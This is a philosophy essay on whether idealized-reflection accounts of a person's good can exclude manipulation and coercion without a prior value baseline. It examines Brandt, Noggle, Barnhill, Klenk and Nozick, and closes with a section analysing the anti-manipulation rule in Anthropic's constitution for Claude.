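Some desires survive Brandt's procedure because almost nothing can change them. Sennett gives the examples of a compulsive eater who knows all the dangers and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family. These desires are rational by Brandt's definition if the facts have no effect on them. Brandt accepted this consequence, writing that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing will extinguish them. By the same reasoning, a child whose teachers had drilled her in obedience thoroughly enough would grow up with a rational desire to obey.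 Brandt's list restricts what may influence people while they reflect, but it could fail to exclude manipulation that ended before they began.

A critic also cannot object that the alcoholic is ignoring relevant facts. Piper argues that Brandt's definition of relevance is circular, because information counts as relevant only if it affects the desire. On this definition, if the alcoholic reads a medical journal's account of what alcohol does to the liver and wants oblivion as much as before, those facts are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational.

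Sennett suggests a third category. Desires that the procedure weakens would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and the rest would be neither. This would avoid calling the alcoholic's desire rational, but it wouldn't allow us to criticize it either. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, would go further and use more powerful techniques on "clearly mistaken desires". That requires knowing which desires are mistaken before the treatment starts.

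Brandt also risked classifying too many desires as irrational. Conditioning produces fondness for Christmas carols and love for one's mother, as well as the craving for condensed milk. These desires might weaken too if people reminded themselves often enough of how each thing differed from whatever first made it attractive. As Piper reports, Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would *actually* diminish it, not because we can conceive of its doing so. She replies that what would actually happen is still hypothetical, so the distinction achieves nothing. This seems too quick, because we can conceive of a dropped rubber ball shattering even though it would actually bounce. But Brandt's answer has the odd implication that loving one's mother is rational because the love is hard to get rid of, and that an alcoholic's desire for oblivion can be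 rational for the same reason.

Piper distinguishes two ways of understanding the procedure. On what she calls the democratic interpretation, a desire is rational because it survives the procedure, no matter why it survives. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives because the person, having faced the facts, recognizes that it is rational. These interpretations roughly match the constitutive and evidential readings. Piper attributes the democratic interpretation to Brandt and thinks it prevents him from identifying any desire as clearly rational. The elite interpretation would fit the mother and the alcoholic better, but Brandt would then have to explain what makes a desire rational and how people recognize this, which he had hoped to avoid.

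### Comparing whole lives

Rosati doubts that any single advisor could appreciate all the lives open to a person, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. Brandt's version is more modest because it uses only available information and asks how an ordinary person would respond. According to Norlin, Rosati uses the term "ordinary optimal conditions" for being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, and Brandt's version is closer to this.

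But even the available information may be too much to consider at once. Piper quotes Brandt's admission that people can't get everything "adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time". Brandt concluded that they should do their best and accept that they will fall short of ideal rationality. So they have to take the facts in some order, which his rules don't specify. That order may affect what they end up wanting, as it might for the altruist who reads the egoist novel before she ever nurses a sick friend.

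Brandt has a better answer to Rosati's other argument, that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. Her advisor would need empathy to understand their discomfort. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants for her. Brandt avoids this problem by asking about the woman's own reactions.

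Brandt's theory leaves out any information a person is unable to take in. The philosopher Don Loeb thinks every theory of this kind faces a trade-off. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains his challenge, Brandt keeps a person's good tied to her desires but has to ignore facts that may matter to it. Railton can include those facts, but the desires that count then belong to an improved version of her.

Rosati also objects that these theories identify people with their present motives, although a person's ideal of who she wants to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a theorist can include such ideals among the person's motives. The woman's wish to be kinder would then count, even if she felt no empathy yet. But the theorist would still have to say how much weight it should have against her other desires.

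### How far Brandt can get

The best defence of Brandt is that his rules govern how people reflect without specifying what they should want. Under these rules, Owen Wingrave's family could describe army life in as much detail as they liked, but they could not invoke a heroic ancestor, call Owen a coward or offer him money to enlist. This would exclude most of the year's talk about honour without anyone having to decide whether soldiering is worthwhile. The same rules would prevent Owen's friend from calling war barbaric. Both sides might agree to the rules in advance, though they would never agree to a value baseline.

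The rules might still favour the friend, because he can describe wounds and mud in plain factual language, while the family can hardly explain honour without using value words. This uneven effect doesn't prove that the rules are biased, since a ban on lying also hurts some causes more than others. But we have a good reason to ban lying regardless of which side benefits. To justify banning words like "honour", Brandt has to say that they add only pressure to the facts. The family would reject this claim about the nature of value, which is part of what they and Brandt disagree about.

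Brandt can also say that he stipulated the procedure and never claimed it was the only correct one. Sennett calls Brandt's definition of the good a "reforming definition", a proposal for how to talk in future. Another philosopher could allow relaxation, or vary the pictures and the order, and see which desires survived every version. A desire that survived them all would depend little on any one choice of presentation. This partly answers Velleman, though somebody still has to decide which versions to try.

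A stipulation can't explain why the results should matter to anyone. Sennett notes that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too, and he asks why a desire's response to facts should tell us more about it than its response to a drug. The question is easier to answer for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to respond to facts, and a drug changes them only by disrupting that process. Sobel's norm of accuracy gives a partial answer for desires. If the man who craves condensed milk has a false picture of it, he has a reason to correct it. But once he sees the milk as it is, accuracy gives him no reason to go over the facts another fifty times to see whether the craving wears out.

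On the evidential reading, Brandt can treat the fiftieth repetition as a rough test of how deep the craving is and weigh the result against whatever else he knows. But if surviving the procedure is what makes a desire rational, he has to say that whether the craving is rational depends on how much repetition it can withstand.

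## Definitions of manipulation and the standards they use

Brandt banned particular influences, such as prestige and extrinsic reward, without saying what all manipulation has in common. Philosophers who try to define manipulation are looking for that common feature. If a purely descriptive definition fitted the clear cases, a theorist could write it into an idealization procedure, which would cast doubt on the second premise of the five-step argument.

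A definition of manipulation would have to cover a wide range of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing but she plans to do another. He has tried to persuade her with reasons and failed. He could instead charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

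These are tactics of *ordinary manipulation*. Philosophers who write about free will are usually concerned with what the encyclopedia calls *global manipulation*, which means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, perhaps by brain surgery or intensive indoctrination. The surgeon who made Lonnie-Plus devoted to him came close to this, whereas Owen Wingrave's family only talked over dinner. Idealized reflection has to be free of both kinds, but few philosophers have studied how they relate, and the main definitions concern the ordinary kind.

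### Bypassing reason

People often say that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as popular legend describes it, in which a message too brief to notice makes a cinema audience want Coca-Cola. It doesn't fit Irving's nagging of Tonya, who can think clearly about how much more of it she is willing to put up with, and may give in for that reason.

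A looser definition counts as manipulation any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". But the looser definition also covers cases that few of us would call manipulation. Photographs of diseased lungs can put someone off smoking without telling them anything new, and people dress smartly for interviews to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify. We could count suitable appeals to emotion as rational, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would then have to say which appeals are suitable, and that is close to the original question of what counts as manipulation.

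The literal version hardly needs a prior standard, since psychologists could investigate whether a message entered someone's deliberation. The looser versions need a standard for reasoning, and possibly more. Massimo Renzo, for example, thinks manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, and deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action.

Under Renzo's definition, whether a novelist could manipulate the altruist by giving her the egoist novel depends on what reasons she has. If her reasons come from her existing concerns, a book that makes her forget about strangers interferes with her response to those reasons. If everyone has most reason to look after themselves, the book helps her respond to her reasons. So the definition might require only a reasoning standard or a full value baseline, depending on the theory of reasons we combine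 it with.

### Influence that people don't notice

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more simply as "hidden influence", meaning influence that people "aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of". An investigator could apply most of this definition without deciding what people should value, or even how they should reason.

The definition works well for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. A patient who has never heard of this effect will probably not notice it. Some people defend such framing by arguing that the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The encyclopedia counters this with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train with a rival for the same job. Jones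 can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes.

But much manipulation is open. Tonya almost certainly notices that Irving is nagging her. Radim Bělohrad suggests that only the manipulator's real intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one. The definition may also cover too much. Parents who love music might play it constantly in the hope that their child will love it too, and the child may never realize that they had any influence.

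As a non-manipulation condition, this definition would also add nothing to the requirement of full information, because a fully informed person knows about every influence on her, so none of them is hidden. Yet knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023) describes Megan, who feels neglected and flirts with a shop assistant in front of her partner, Darcy. He knows that she is only doing it to make him jealous, and he feels jealous anyway. The altruist might likewise understand exactly how the egoist novel affects its readers and still become an egoist.

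### Pressure that falls short of coercion

Some open tactics work by making it unpleasant to refuse. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but agrees because it feels awkward to resist. Faden and her colleagues count this as manipulation because the doctor's influence is stronger than rational persuasion and weaker than coercion.

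Defining manipulation solely as pressure would leave out Iago, who ruins Othello in Shakespeare's play through insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief, with hardly any pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. They still have to distinguish manipulative pressure from ordinary social pressure. A woman who tells her brother she will be sad if he misses her wedding makes it harder for him to stay away, but she also tells him something he ought to know.

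Joel Rudinow held that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. We can describe how unpleasant refusing would be without making a value judgment, but it is harder to call something a weakness without making one. If Owen Wingrave's family pressured him by appealing to his wish not to disappoint them, his friend might regard this wish as a weakness, while the family would call it loyalty.

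### Levers and their ideal settings

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle tries to find what eight very different examples of manipulation have in common. They include a swindler who poses as a police officer, Satan tempting Christ to break his fast, and an adult who sulks to get his way. In another, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

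Noggle suggests that a person who acts manipulatively is trying to lead someone else astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three "psychological levers", each with ideal settings, and the manipulator tries to move another person's levers away from those settings. Since few people have ideal beliefs or feelings to begin with, he adds that the manipulator must be trying to move them further from the ideal than they already are.

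One ideal for belief is truth, so lying is manipulation. The other is that people should attend to all and only the true beliefs relevant to their situation. Iago often violates this second ideal by drawing Othello's attention to red herrings. A fundraiser for a good cause violates it by not mentioning that most donations will go to salaries and other overheads.

Desires are ideal when they match the person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. A tempter tries to upset this match. Satan can tempt Christ by making him want bread more than he wants to do what he thinks best, without convincing him that he should eat. Skinner's students gave him a desire to move towards the door without persuading him that there was any reason to go there.

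For Noggle, emotions should fit the situation, which means they should rest on true beliefs and be of the right kind. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. Emotions also affect what people notice, and ideally they draw attention to whatever matters most. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should, without changing her beliefs, since she already knows what he would like to eat.

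An attraction of this account is that the same technique can count as manipulation in one case and not in another. Noggle regards it as moral persuasion when a speaker vividly describes starving children so that her listeners will give the children's suffering the weight she thinks it deserves. He regards it as therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do. He concludes that no list of inherently manipulative influences could be adequate. Brandt's restrictions on reflection are much like such a list.

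The account explains pressure less well. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. He may not be trying to give her a false belief or an unfitting emotion, since she has good reason to be frightened. In 2025 Noggle proposed the Mistake Account, on which manipulators who use pressure get people to act against their better judgment. This would explain why some people give in to nagging. But Carola might sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking that Mark will carry out his threat, so eating it would not go against her better judgment.

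### What each lever requires

The three levers need different prior standards. For beliefs, the standard is truth, which is the accuracy norm behind Sobel's ice cream test. This standard doesn't favour any particular values, at least when the beliefs are about ordinary facts.

The ideal for desires is also fairly neutral, since it compares a person's desires only with her own beliefs about her reasons. But for the same reason it doesn't exclude much manipulation. A surgeon who made Lonnie-Plus devoted to him could also make Lonnie-Plus believe that he had every reason to be devoted. The desire would then match the belief, and anyone who objected would have to say that the belief was false.

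Noggle points out that relevance and fitting emotion are the most problematic standards. There is no procedure for deciding which information is relevant to a situation, a problem that had already bothered AI researchers for some time when he was writing. There are also no settled criteria for which emotion a situation calls for. Reasonable people disagree about whether to be angry or merely annoyed, ashamed or just regretful, and Noggle is not sure that there is an objective standard.

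Some of these disagreements are about facts. If Peter learns that Mary cancelled the picnic because she was in hospital, he will probably see that anger is out of place. Others are about values. Carlsmith's Giovanni has to decide whether a distant child's life is relevant when he buys an expensive suit. Someone who describes the child to him is either pointing out the most important fact about the purchase or distracting him with something barely relevant. We can't tell which without a view about what he owes to distant children.

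### Whose ideals count?

Noggle considers dealing with these disagreements by using objective ideals, the target's ideals or the influencer's ideals. He chooses the influencer's, so an influencer acts manipulatively when trying to move someone away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person.

He gives two reasons. One is that manipulation then resembles lying, since a person lies by asserting something she doesn't believe, whether or not it is true. The other is that influencers can tell whether they are manipulating, and it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't know when they are doing it.

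As a result, sincere people can't manipulate, and Noggle accepts this. In his view, a racist who tries to spread racial fears he considers justified is not acting manipulatively. Noggle adds that we can still condemn the man for his racism, and that his sincere advice may do more harm than a cynic's manipulation. He says the same about an advertiser who believes what his advertisements imply, and compares him to someone who preaches that the earth is flat and isn't lying, because he believes it.

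On Noggle's definition, a sincere cult recruiter isn't acting manipulatively if he is trying to bring students' beliefs, desires and emotions closer to what he takes to be ideal. He may believe that his leader is divine, that family ties are an illusion and that doubt is a symptom of spiritual sickness. The definition clears him even if he surrounds lonely students with affection, keeps them up all night singing, and tells them to ignore any doubts they have in the morning.

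Dunstan, who defends and extends Noggle's account, calls this kind of difficulty the "Sincere Manipulator Problem". He also argues that the account should cover "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This might apply to one of Dunstan's own examples, a wealthy television preacher who has spent ten years warning that the world is about to end while selling emergency rations. If she has never cared whether her prophecies are true, she is manipulating her audience. But the extension would not cover a preacher or recruiter who cares about the truth and gets it wrong.

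Noggle's result is defensible for deciding whom to blame. It is much less useful for deciding whether someone has reflected well, because the recruiter's sincerity doesn't improve the student's state of mind after a night without sleep. Noggle deliberately takes *acting manipulatively* as his basic notion, but a theorist of idealized reflection needs to start from *being manipulated*.

Such a theorist also has to deal with influences that nobody intends. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. In many cases where algorithms choose what people see on social media, nobody has such an intention. Similarly, the order in which the altruist happens to read her novels could shape her values without anyone planning it.

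Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says Noggle's account leaves unclear whether influencers must make some effort to put themselves in the other person's position before deciding what is ideal for that person. Werner argues that Noggle can't specify such a requirement in a way that makes the account plausible and definite without making it depend on whether the influencer's beliefs about the ideal are valid.

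Suppose the recruiter imagines himself as one of the students, but pictures her as secretly longing to be rid of her family because he thinks everybody is. If this meets the requirement, the requirement achieves very little. Even if he has to imagine her accurately, he could learn how much she loves her family and still regard that love as part of her sickness. To say that he has misunderstood what is ideal for her, we need a standard that doesn't come from him.

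We could use the student's ideals instead. If she thinks people should make big decisions when they are rested and free to ask questions, then the recruiter is manipulating her by her own standard, however sincere he is. But a student who grew up in the cult may agree with him that doubt is a sickness. Gretel might have learned as a child that a sulking man should always get his way, so Hansel would be moving her towards her own ideal. This standard can also be too broad, since somebody who thinks feelings should never affect a decision would have to regard every appeal to compassion as manipulation. Asking what ideals these people would hold after better reflection would only restart the regress.

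Objective ideals would not depend on the recruiter's delusions or the student's upbringing. Jason Hanna and some other philosophers think manipulation involves states of mind that really are faulty, not ones that somebody merely considers faulty. But someone then has to know which states of mind are faulty before the reflection starts. That is easy enough for beliefs about how many hours of sleep people need, but for beliefs about the importance of family ties, it requires a baseline for what people should value.

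A theorist might be able to combine these options by using an objective standard for factual beliefs and the target's own standard for relevance and emotion. This would count against the recruiter if he told students falsehoods about what happens to people who leave, and it would not require any official view of how much families matter. I think a defender of a procedural account would do better with this combination than with any of Noggle's three options alone. But it would not settle how to judge the egoist novel, which contains no falsehoods and changes, among other things, the altruist's ideas about what is relevant. The theorist would still have to decide whether to judge the novel's effect by the ideas she had before she read it or the ones she has afterwards.

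### Barnhill's amendment

Anne Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. She defines manipulation as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person falls short of the ideals for these attitudes in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest", or probably not in her self-interest in the present case. Direct influence means changing someone's attitudes without changing her options.

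The amendment matters for harmless or helpful errors. Suppose a coach leads a runner to slightly overestimate her chances, an error that usually helps runners. The coach manipulates her on Noggle's definition, because he is trying to make her believe something he thinks is false, but probably not on Barnhill's.

But some manipulation seems to be good for people. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Most people would be glad he succeeded but would still prefer that he had found another way. Barnhill could reply that the tactic makes Tonya fall short in a way that is *typically* bad for people, even though it helped her this time. She would then have to say how broadly to describe what Irving did, since frightening people is often bad for them but frightening them away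 from abusive partners usually isn't.

Barnhill's definition requires a view about what is in a person's interests, which is a value baseline. This baseline is particularly awkward for theories of a person's good. On the constitutive reading, reflection free of manipulation is supposed to determine what is in Lonnie's interests, so using his interests to identify manipulation would be circular.

A modest baseline that counts only obvious interests, such as health, safety and money, is not always enough to determine whether influence goes against a person's interests. If a monk persuades a banker to join a monastery, the banker gives up money and possibly a comfortable old age. Whether this is against his interests depends on what else is good for him, and he may still have been working that out when he met the monk.

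### Not caring about reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators are trying to do and too little to what they fail to care about. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, only because she wants to be elected. The voters don't fall short of any ideal, since they accept good arguments for a true conclusion. Klenk still thinks she manipulates them, because she would have used bad arguments if those had worked better.

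On his account, manipulation is negligent influence. He states two conditions that an influencer should satisfy:

- *Negligence I*: if a method of influence had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- *Negligence II*: if the influencer had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

Anyone who violates either condition manipulates. A method reveals reasons when it makes people more likely to act, think or feel in ways that reasons support, because they recognize those reasons. The method can be an argument, a picture or a show of emotion. These conditions explain several cases that cause trouble for Noggle. Mark threatens to hurt himself to get Carola to eat his cooking. He chooses the threat because it will work, and doesn't care whether it helps her see a reason to eat. Similarly, a cafeteria manager puts salad at eye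 level because students will then eat more of it. He wants them to be healthy, but doesn't care whether they understand why they should be.

The account seems to apply too widely. A bored tutor might explain a proof correctly because it is in the lesson plan, and would have read out a horoscope if that had been in the plan. He violates Negligence I, but it would be strange to say that he manipulated his pupils into believing the theorem. Klenk allows that manipulation is sometimes harmless, but the tutor's indifference is irrelevant to whether his pupils have reflected well. Likewise, excluding the politician's arguments from idealized reflection would deprive the voters of good arguments because of a defect in her character.

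The sincere recruiter raises the opposite problem. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later statement of his view, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence towards a goal by means whose choice is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons. The recruiter thinks that the students have excellent reasons to join and that a night of singing will help them see those reasons. He may have chosen the singing for that purpose, in which case he is not a manipulator on this definition.

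Negligence II might give a different result, because it concerns what a method would really have revealed. If there are no good reasons to join the cult, the singing can't have revealed any. Most people would want this verdict, but we can reach it only by deciding what the students have reason to do. So Klenk's account needs a substantial prior standard to exclude sincere manipulators, and the version that needs less of one doesn't exclude them.

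### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think the search for a definition of manipulation is hopeless. Felicia Ackerman argues that "manipulation" is associated with many features, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or, by itself, sufficient. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are manipulative to the extent that they resemble typical cases of operating a person like a machine. The relevant features include exploiting someone's vulnerabilities, being hard to see through and having effects the person doesn't want.

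This would explain why every definition so far has convincing counterexamples. It is less helpful for deciding whether the altruist's idealized self may read the egoist novel. If influences can be more or less manipulative, the theorist needs to choose how much manipulation is too much and how much each feature counts. Cohen doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. He counts soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, and a procedure that excluded all such kindness might leave people too anxious to think.

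Barnhill has suggested that, for many questions in applied ethics, it is more practical to identify the feature of an influence that made us suspicious and ask whether influences with that feature are a problem than to argue about the word "manipulation". Theorists of idealized reflection could likewise object that the recruiter's methods leave students too tired to notice contradictions. That objection is about the students' reasoning and doesn't depend on the value of family ties. They would need a separate reason to object to the novel, since its readers may be alert.

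### When guilt is deserved

The encyclopedia suggests that perhaps Irving isn't being manipulative if he makes Tonya feel guilty about a plan that is seriously immoral. Suppose she intends to leave her small children alone for a weekend while she goes skiing, and Irving makes her feel terrible by describing how frightened they will be. Now suppose she intends to leave them with their grandmother, whom they adore, and Irving uses the same tone of voice to make her feel just as bad. He seems much more manipulative in the second case.

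This looks like evidence that nobody can identify manipulation without a value baseline. One objection is that Irving is manipulative in both cases and his manipulation is merely *justified* in the first. A good cause doesn't by itself stop something from being manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who needs to find it. If he tricks her into revealing where it is, most of us would still say that he manipulated her, and that he was right to do so.

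But guilt is special because to feel guilty is, roughly, to feel that one has done wrong. When Tonya feels guilty about abandoning her children, the feeling is accurate, much as fear is accurate when there is a tiger in the room. It seems wrong to say Irving manipulated her because he helped her see that her plan is wrong, rather than just making her feel bad for a good cause.

The other objection is that the two cases also differ in their facts, because the children would be in danger in only one of them. Perhaps Irving manipulates Tonya in the second case only because he makes her picture the children frightened when they will actually be baking cakes with their grandmother. A rule against misleading people would cover this without setting a standard for how parents should behave.

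To test this objection, we need a case in which everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose a film-maker records an ordinary day in a typical, legal slaughterhouse. She adds no music or commentary, and the film is accurate in every detail. A man who has eaten meat all his life watches it and feels deeply guilty. If eating meat is wrong, the film has shown him something he had managed to ignore, but if it isn't, the film has produced misplaced guilt, perhaps as the film-maker intended. Learning more facts about slaughterhouses won't settle which description is right.

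So some judgments about manipulation depend on moral views, at least if we accept a definition that mentions fitting emotions. This is different from saying that manipulation is wrong by definition, as murder is if we define it as wrongful killing. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrong because he thinks moral arguments should start from objective facts about a situation. Someone could agree with Wood, define manipulation partly as causing unfitting guilt, and still need a moral view to know when guilt is unfitting. The same applies to shame, resentment and admiration.

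Some judgments about manipulation don't require a value baseline. If Irving falsely tells Tonya that her children are ill, he manipulates her regardless of what she should have been doing that weekend. When the recruiter keeps students awake until they can't follow an argument, a reasoning standard is enough to condemn it. The guilt example shows that some cases do depend on moral views, but we can limit how much we assume about what people should value. We could rely on moral views that almost everyone shares, such as the view that parents shouldn't abandon small children. We could also admit any emotion that a person feels in response to accurate information, and let the man decide for himself what to make of the film. The second approach drops the requirement that emotions be fitting, so it would also admit a film that made people ashamed of a harmless habit by showing it accurately and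 in disgusting detail.

But people need idealized reflection mainly for questions like the one about meat, and rarely to tell them not to abandon their children. They don't share a moral view about meat, and whether the film counts as manipulation depends on the answer they are looking for.

### A working rule

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, includes a rule against manipulation. Under this rule, Claude uses only "legitimate epistemic actions" to change people's beliefs and actions, such as sharing evidence, providing demonstrations, giving "well-reasoned arguments", and appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Claude should never try to convince people that something is true by appealing to their self-interest, as in bribery, or by exploiting "psychological weaknesses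 or biases". Elsewhere the constitution describes manipulation as trying to influence someone through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

This rule combines several of the definitions above. Its reference to bypassing rational agency comes from the first family, its mention of weaknesses recalls Rudinow, and the words "accurate and relevant" are close to Noggle's. The list of permitted methods is stricter than the definition. Nagging may not bypass anyone's rational agency, but it isn't a way of sharing evidence, so Claude shouldn't do it.

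Some of the wording is almost purely descriptive. An observer could usually tell whether Claude had offered someone a bribe, provided a demonstration or mentioned an emotion without deciding whether it should have. "Accurate" is a standard, but a harmless one for ordinary facts. The ban on bribery also rests on a fairly neutral standard of reasoning, since money can give people a reason to *say* that the earth is flat without being evidence that it is.

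"Well-reasoned" and "biases" plainly refer to standards of good reasoning. Psychologists identify a bias by comparing people's choices with those they think a rational person would make. "Legitimate" and "illegitimate" are normative words that get most of their meaning from the examples. "Relevant", "weaknesses" and "exploit" are the hardest to classify, because a reasoning standard is only sometimes enough to apply them. A fear of spiders is presumably a weakness if Claude uses it to sell someone a house, but it is less clear whether a person's tenderness towards animals is one.

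Suppose the man who watched the slaughterhouse film asks Claude whether he should stop eating meat. Claude can tell him what scientists know about pain in pigs. It may also appeal to his compassion, provided the appeal is accurate and relevant. But he is more or less asking whether compassion for pigs is relevant to what he eats.

Another clause of the constitution helps here. Under it, Claude should offer "balanced perspectives where relevant", be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. So Claude could explain why people disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters, and leave the man to decide. This avoids taking sides about meat, but not about everything. Few people would want a balanced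 discussion of slavery to give its defenders equal time, and excluding them depends on a moral judgment about slavery.

The rule also differs from Noggle's account in whose standard it uses. The constitution's truthfulness requirement, like the ordinary notion of lying, concerns what Claude *believes* to be true. The non-manipulation clause requires that appeals actually be accurate and relevant, so Claude's belief that they are is not enough. Read literally, the clause would count against a sincere recruiter, and against a sincere AI system with mistaken ideas about what matters. In practice, Claude has to apply the rule using its own judgment of what is relevant.

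None of this is a serious objection to the rule as a guide to conduct. Anthropic describes the constitution on its website as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and the company doesn't claim that whatever people value after talking to Claude is valuable. But on the constitutive reading, anyone who used such conversations as an idealization procedure would have to say why compassion for pigs is or isn't relevant before the man had worked out what he should care about.

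## Coercion, unequal power and free discussion

Freedom from coercion looks like the simplest part of the non-manipulation condition, because threats are usually easier to recognize than misplaced compassion. Philosophers mostly use "coercion" in a narrow sense: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets aside disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation, and focuses on cases more like a robber with a gun. Even then, many theorists think we can identify coercion only by comparing the victim's situation with some baseline. They have openly debated the right baseline since 1969, whereas writers on manipulation tend to leave theirs implicit.

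### Threats, offers and the normal course of events

The argument began with a paper by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. On his analysis, slightly simplified, a man coerces a woman into not doing something by telling her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive to her than not doing it. She must find this credible and hold back partly to avoid the consequence. If she does it anyway, he has only tried to coerce her.

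Ordinary offers have much the same structure as threats. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether the proposal makes someone worse or better off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". By this test, the robber is making a threat because people aren't normally shot for keeping their money, while the company is making an offer because people normally go without drugs they haven't paid for.

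Nozick then described a case in which "normal" could mean two things. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next morning's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if "normal" means what the slave can expect, but a threat if it means how people ought to treat him, because nobody should be beating him.

Most people feel sure that the owner coerces the slave. But if only threats coerce, using the expected course of events as a purely descriptive baseline misclassifies the case as non-coercive. The second premise of the five-step argument needs this sort of counterexample.

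When the expected and moral baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moral baseline applies. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable favour as well. We may suppose that the dealer morally shouldn't supply drugs at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the expected baseline applies, and the new demand is a threat.

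The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case. But people can prefer almost anything. Employees might prefer to be paid without working, and by that standard an employer who threatens to fire people for never turning up would be coercing them. The slave's preference gives a sensible answer because Nozick has already narrowed the choice to two baselines, one of them moral.

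### Rights or wants

In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer defends an openly moral test. A proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that it would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This second condition also requires a moral judgment, since someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet might still be expected to refuse to commit a murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepts that several baselines for judging whether someone is made worse off are useful, and thinks the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

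Zimmerman objects that a moral test makes the idea of coercion redundant. Socialists and their opponents have long disagreed about whether capitalists coerce workers into accepting low wages. If we had to decide whether capitalism violates workers' rights before we could call it coercive, we would already have settled the main issue, and the label would no longer matter. Zimmerman thinks that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that we should therefore be able to identify it without a theory of rights.

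He therefore accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, but argues that some offers are coercive. An offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from a different, feasible position and the person making the offer is actively keeping them out of it. Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. In a variant, the other owner happens to find the man first and makes the same offer. Both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

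This test is close to descriptive, though it is not always clear what counts as actively preventing something. Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces the sick. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, charging the same price would only be exploitation.

A journal editor suggested a harder pair of cases. In the first, a man steals a worker's car, which the worker needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if the worker does an unpleasant job. In the second, the worker had stolen the car from the man years earlier, and the man takes it back and offers it to the worker on the same terms. The only important difference is who has a right to the car. If only the first offer is coercive, then whether an offer is coercive depends on rights after all. Zimmerman was unsure about the second case, and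 replied that a good theory may require us to give up a few intuitions.

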